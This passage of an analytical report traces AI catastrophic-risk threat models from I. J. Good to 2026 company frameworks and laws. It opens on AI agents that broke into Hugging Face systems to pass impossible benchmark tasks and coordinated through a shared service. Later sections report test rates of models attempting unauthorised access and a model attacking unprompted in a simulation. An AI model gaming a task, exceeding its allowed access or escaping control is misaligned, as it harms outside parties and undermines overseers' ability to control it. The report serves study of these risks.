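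The other reading is that the attack was a failure of security and management. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. The benchmark contained impossible tasks, the agents shared a service that let them communicate, and staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. Although OpenAI had lost track of its agents, it was still able to stop the evaluations and shut down the research model once it understood what was happening.

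Better engineering would probably have prevented the break-in, but it would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. The warning-sign reading best explains why the agents attempted the attack, even though the engineering reading best explains how it succeeded. The agents' inclinations matter more for catastrophic risk, because containment has to keep working as agents become more capable, while an agent that reports an impossible task and stops is much less dangerous when containment fails.

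The attack is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take over. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they focused less on Hugging Face when it didn't help them get one. The July attack did involve operators who noticed too late, but a catastrophe from the same cause would also require a task for which lasting control over people was useful and agents able to get that control.

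## How published threat models have changed since the 1960s

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers the company tests for, warns that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI published it in April 2025, fifteen months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. This warning is an example of a threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and under which conditions. People have published threat models for advanced AI since the 1960s. They are weak evidence of how likely each pathway is, because authors write about what they can imagine, study or regulate, but they show what people at the time thought worth guarding against.

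### One machine that improves itself

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which described a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

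Good said little about why a machine might not be docile. His paper is mostly hopeful and opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had come closer to a modern threat model in 1960, when he warned in *Science* that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) described more of the steps that could lead to catastrophe. It distinguished two ways developers could fail. They might build what they intended and find that it was a bad thing to want, or they might intend something good but build a system that did something else. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described how one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate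 the world.

These writers concentrated on a single machine mainly because they thought progress might be very fast. If one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is only about 19% ahead, and there are many systems of similar strength.

New technology had little influence on this first stage. These writers reasoned about ideal agents because no system in 1965 or 2008 could do anything like what Good described. Deep learning was advancing quickly by 2014, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it.

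### From accidents to malicious use

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, brought the subject much closer to existing technology. By then, programs were learning to play video games by trial and error, and companies hoped to use similar methods in the physical world. The paper defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, which is broader than this report's definition because it includes misspecified objectives.

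The paper's main example is an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. It might need more supervision than people have time to give, for example if it has to ask whether to throw away each stray object. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket while experimenting, or bring habits learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous. Researchers could study each of these problems with the systems they already had. Amodei and his co-authors thought accidents could be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios, and that such scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

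This made AI safety a more ordinary research subject, but it left out people who wanted to do harm. Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered deliberate attacks on computers, physical attacks and political manipulation that seemed plausible within about five years. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors, including Amodei. In one of its scenarios, which also involves a cleaning robot, an attacker hides a bomb in the robot, which joins the other cleaning machines in a government ministry, recognises the finance minister's face and explodes.

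Much of this change came from advances in technology. Software had become good at recognising faces and was starting to produce convincing fake images, and small drones were cheap. The contributors mattered too, since security specialists worked on the 2018 report and they tend to ask who might attack.

The report explicitly set aside harms that arise when nobody is malicious, such as a race to the bottom on safety or a conflict that escalates because weapons act too fast, although it described them as important. The next year, Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the report, and Remco Zwetsloot published their argument for studying structural causes.

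### Many systems, then weapons and autonomy

Christiano's two stories about gradual failure also appeared in 2019. They described a world with many AI systems, which matched how companies were starting to use machine learning. Most of the safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020 had come to think a single hostile superintelligence was less likely, but Yudkowsky and Soares were still defending that older threat model in 2025.

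Public attention increased sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement did not mention any pathway to extinction, which probably helped it attract signatures, since people who feared bioweapons and people who feared a takeover could both agree with it.

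Companies could not test a model for "extinction", so their safety frameworks had to name more specific dangers. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, borrowing the idea of rising safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The next level above its existing models covered models that could substantially help with catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. OpenAI published its first framework that December, covering cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks.

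These companies chose weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy partly because language models had started to write code and answer expert questions about biology. They also needed to focus on dangers that they could track by testing whether models had become more capable, and that safeguards might reduce.

Research on threat models soon moved beyond the dangers the companies were testing for. In 2025 Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described AI-enabled coups, neither of which requires a misaligned system. AI agents were beginning to do longer tasks, which made it easier to imagine a government or company that no longer needed most of its people.

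### How a risk enters or leaves a framework

The second version of OpenAI's framework is unusually clear about why it includes a risk. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria. The risk must have a plausible causal route to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreparable.

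The three categories that passed were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold in a category if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a less demanding list of research categories. It says that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information. The difficulty of getting materials and equipment affects the danger itself, while the need for classified information affects whether OpenAI can measure it.

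OpenAI removed persuasion from the second version of its Preparedness Framework, arguing that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole and that the category did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi was unconvinced and pointed to the first version's Critical threshold, which required a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A company can reasonably prioritise risks it can reduce by itself, but this choice doesn't show that persuasion is less dangerous than the categories OpenAI kept.

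The same revision gave misalignment more prominence. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complained that the first version had a single frustrating sentence on alignment. It welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but considered the proposed safeguards badly inadequate. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the new research categories included whether a model can hide its abilities, copy itself or prevent people from shutting it down. These are Bostrom's and Omohundro's concerns in a form that a company might be able to test.

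Anthropic's current policy, version 3 of February 2026, has thresholds for help with known and novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2) and for automated AI research. For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead defends a series of claims to argue that catastrophic harm is unlikely. These include that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from misalignment it knows about. The company needs such an argument because a test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but can't easily show that it would never choose to. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of the claims.

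### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

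New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments made the law closely match California's, and it takes effect in January 2027.

These thresholds are far below both most researchers' definitions of a global catastrophe and OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's financial threshold is at least 200 times California's. OpenAI therefore uses the lower figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, and keeps the higher ones in its *Preparedness Framework*.

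The conditions can matter more than the numbers. Suppose the blackout described at the beginning had killed 60 people. That would meet California's threshold for deaths, but the blackout probably would not count, because the agent that ran the grid was pursuing its score and did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape anyone's control. The "single incident" condition also excludes harm spread across many incidents. If AI-run scams took $2,000 from each of a million people, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single scam would come close to the threshold.

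The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the safety rules in the AI Act. It lists four systemic risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies that sign must also look for other risks, such as major accidents, threats to economic security and concentration of power.

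The code required OpenAI to address manipulation again, a few months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. The company still has no developed way to measure manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and prefers to watch for influence campaigns after release instead of testing models for this ability beforehand. Most of its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory. A law can therefore require a company to address a pathway before anyone knows how to test for it, but the resulting duty may be vague.

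### Which pathways have a threshold

The table compares the three companies' frameworks with the main rules. Google DeepMind's column follows the September 2025 revision of its framework, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

| Pathway or danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code | California, and similarly New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Threshold | Named | Named |
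| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds | No formal threshold | Threshold | Named | Named if the model acts without oversight |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Safeguards once other thresholds are met | Argument in risk reports | Exploratory thresholds | Named | Named |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds | Threshold | Thresholds | Part of loss of control | Not named |
| Mass manipulation | None since 2025 | None | Threshold | Named | Not named |
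| Accidents without misalignment | None | None | None | To consider | Mostly excluded |
| Seizure of power by insiders | None | Partly, in risk reports | None | To consider | Not named |
| Races and gradual disempowerment | None | None | None | To consider, in part | Not named |

Anthropic's partial entry for seizures of power refers to its claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That claim could cover a model that plotters had secretly made loyal to them, but not a government's use of an openly obedient model to suppress its opponents.

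The bottom row is nearly empty mainly because effects on an economy are hard to test. Before release, a developer can run a model hundreds of times under controlled conditions, but nobody can run a national economy twice, once with the model and once without it. The harm may also come from many models combined. If 100 AI products each automate 0.5% of the work that people do, every one of them could pass a test that allows 1%, yet together they would automate half of that work.

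Gradual disempowerment fits OpenAI's five criteria poorly because a company can't measure it by examining a model. It has a plausible causal route, might be irreversible, and would be severe if you count permanent loss of control and not just deaths. A race between developers fits even less well because it isn't something a model can do.

This explains why companies leave structural risks out of their frameworks, but governments could still measure some signs of them. They already publish labour's share of national income, and they could monitor how many soldiers or officials AI systems replace. They could also set thresholds for these figures, although agreeing on a response would be much harder for them than for a company deciding to delay a model.

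Competition appears in the frameworks as a reason for exceptions. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but do not prevent one. For example, if a rival's safeguards scored 20 on some scale, a company could lower its own from 80 to 30 and still have the stronger safeguards.

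Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do alone from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic says it can't commit to following the stricter measures unilaterally.

### Threshold decisions in 2026

OpenAI first applied its Critical level in 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

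Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment with experts, it built an attack against a protected browser. The attack could run commands on a user's computer once the user opened a file.

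OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover both malicious use of Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. Early AI threat models tended to focus on one or the other. The ability to break into well-defended systems makes a model dangerous in both cases.

The evidence for the safeguards is mixed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the models' cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once, so a lot depends on the classifiers and monitoring behind them. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried in 56% of cases to get into systems it should have left alone, while Astra never did. But Astra attacked without being asked in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, so its good behaviour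 in the Hugging Face tests may not carry over to different situations.

The framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some training and continued other work under stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many of Astra's workloads were still on hold on 18 August, while others already met the new requirements. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether this satisfied the framework, because version 2 contains no published standard for Critical safeguards.

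In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It treated the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not as able to help experts create novel ones with much greater potential for harm.

### Good's explosion as a company threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a document for investors that it had met the numerical threshold in its policy for AI that accelerates AI research. I. J. Good described this process in 1965.

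Zinner explains that a company can meet this threshold either by having a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by observing or expecting a doubling of the baseline pace of progress. For the second route, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the acceleration must seem likely to continue.

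Anthropic relied on the second route and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably had not met the threshold. This is compatible with its claim about the trend, because the assessment covered only one model. Relying on expectations is also a sensible precaution, since the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time it shows up in benchmark results. But Anthropic hasn't published its forecast, so outsiders can't check it.

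According to Zinner, METR calculated from unredacted figures that progress at Anthropic had reached 1.97 times the baseline rate, just below the threshold of 2. That 1.5% gap is surely much smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's broader conclusion that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

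Crossing a threshold at one company may also mean something different from crossing one at another. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a step between models that takes four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024. Under Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, the same step would take about ten weeks.

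### Revisions since October

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic removed a goal from its safety roadmap because it had already met it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the goal, which was to have an automated system match or exceed outside bug bounty participants at finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers by January 2027. A company can complete a safety goal like this because it has a clear comparison and an end date.

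OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) shows how the Hugging Face attack changed the company's assumptions. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or release, and no longer relies on sandboxes alone to contain capable models. The company had announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but had apparently not published a third version by early December.

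Both companies went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), and control over the pace of development. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. None of the five principles specifically addresses people using AI to seize power, which Amodei had earlier called his greater worry.

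Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. OpenAI argues that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. Unlike most older accounts of a runaway machine, this argument doesn't require the system to have a bad goal. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

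OpenAI wants to base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average about as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.

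Both proposals address competition more directly than the earlier frameworks did. OpenAI argues that common limits would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. Such limits would change the incentives in the earlier example of Alpha and Beta, but OpenAI does not say who would enforce them or what role governments would play.

### How strong the evidence is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the broadest official comparison of the evidence. It treats cyber misuse as well supported, since criminals and state-backed groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Fraud and other AI-assisted crime are also well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common or harmful they are. The report found good experimental evidence that AI-written material can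 change people's views, but less evidence that it is widely used for manipulation outside experiments.

The report's evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, but these precautions are not evidence that the models would. The report also says that current systems have ordinary failures, such as inventing facts and writing faulty code, and warns that AI agents make these failures more dangerous because people have fewer chances to step in.

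The report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control, though they were improving at relevant tasks and increasingly recognised when they were being tested. The Hugging Face attack, five months after the report came out, strengthened the evidence that agents will break out of their limits, but not that they could stay out of control. The report also found no clear effect on total employment, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations. Neither this labour-market evidence nor the early evidence that relying on AI weakens critical thinking comes close to establishing gradual disempowerment.

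The rules do not follow this order. The evidence for fraud is far better than the evidence for biological attack, but biological weapons appear in every column of the table and no company has a catastrophic-risk threshold for fraud. That is sensible if potential severity matters more than the number of past victims. But severity can't explain the whole table, because permanent loss of human influence would be about as severe as anything in it.

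### Technology or measurement

Threat models may have followed the technology. From 2016 to 2023, researchers wrote about reward hacking once programs learned from rewards, about fake images once software could make them, and about help with weapons once chatbots could answer expert questions. This explanation fits the earlier period badly, because I. J. Good described self-improving machines about 60 years before any company reported coming close to building one.

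The other explanation is that published threat models increasingly reflected what people could measure and regulate. This best explains the frameworks published since 2023. OpenAI made measurability an explicit criterion, and cited the need for classified information when it moved nuclear weapons to a lower category. The rules are also most specific where companies have tests.

Persuasion is a better test of the two explanations than most pathways, because OpenAI removed the category while models kept getting more persuasive. This supports measurement and regulation over technology as the explanation for changes in threat models. Loss of control is evidence for technology, since it has become more prominent in company documents and law despite being very hard to measure. This is probably because capable agents made an old theoretical concern look practical.

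Technology therefore seems to have influenced which dangers people wrote about, and measurement which of those became thresholds. If so, an empty cell in the table is poor evidence that a pathway is unlikely. The pattern also suggests that companies could soon set a threshold relevant to coups if they had a reliable test for hidden loyalties, but that gradual disempowerment will probably stay out of their frameworks until a government decides to measure it.
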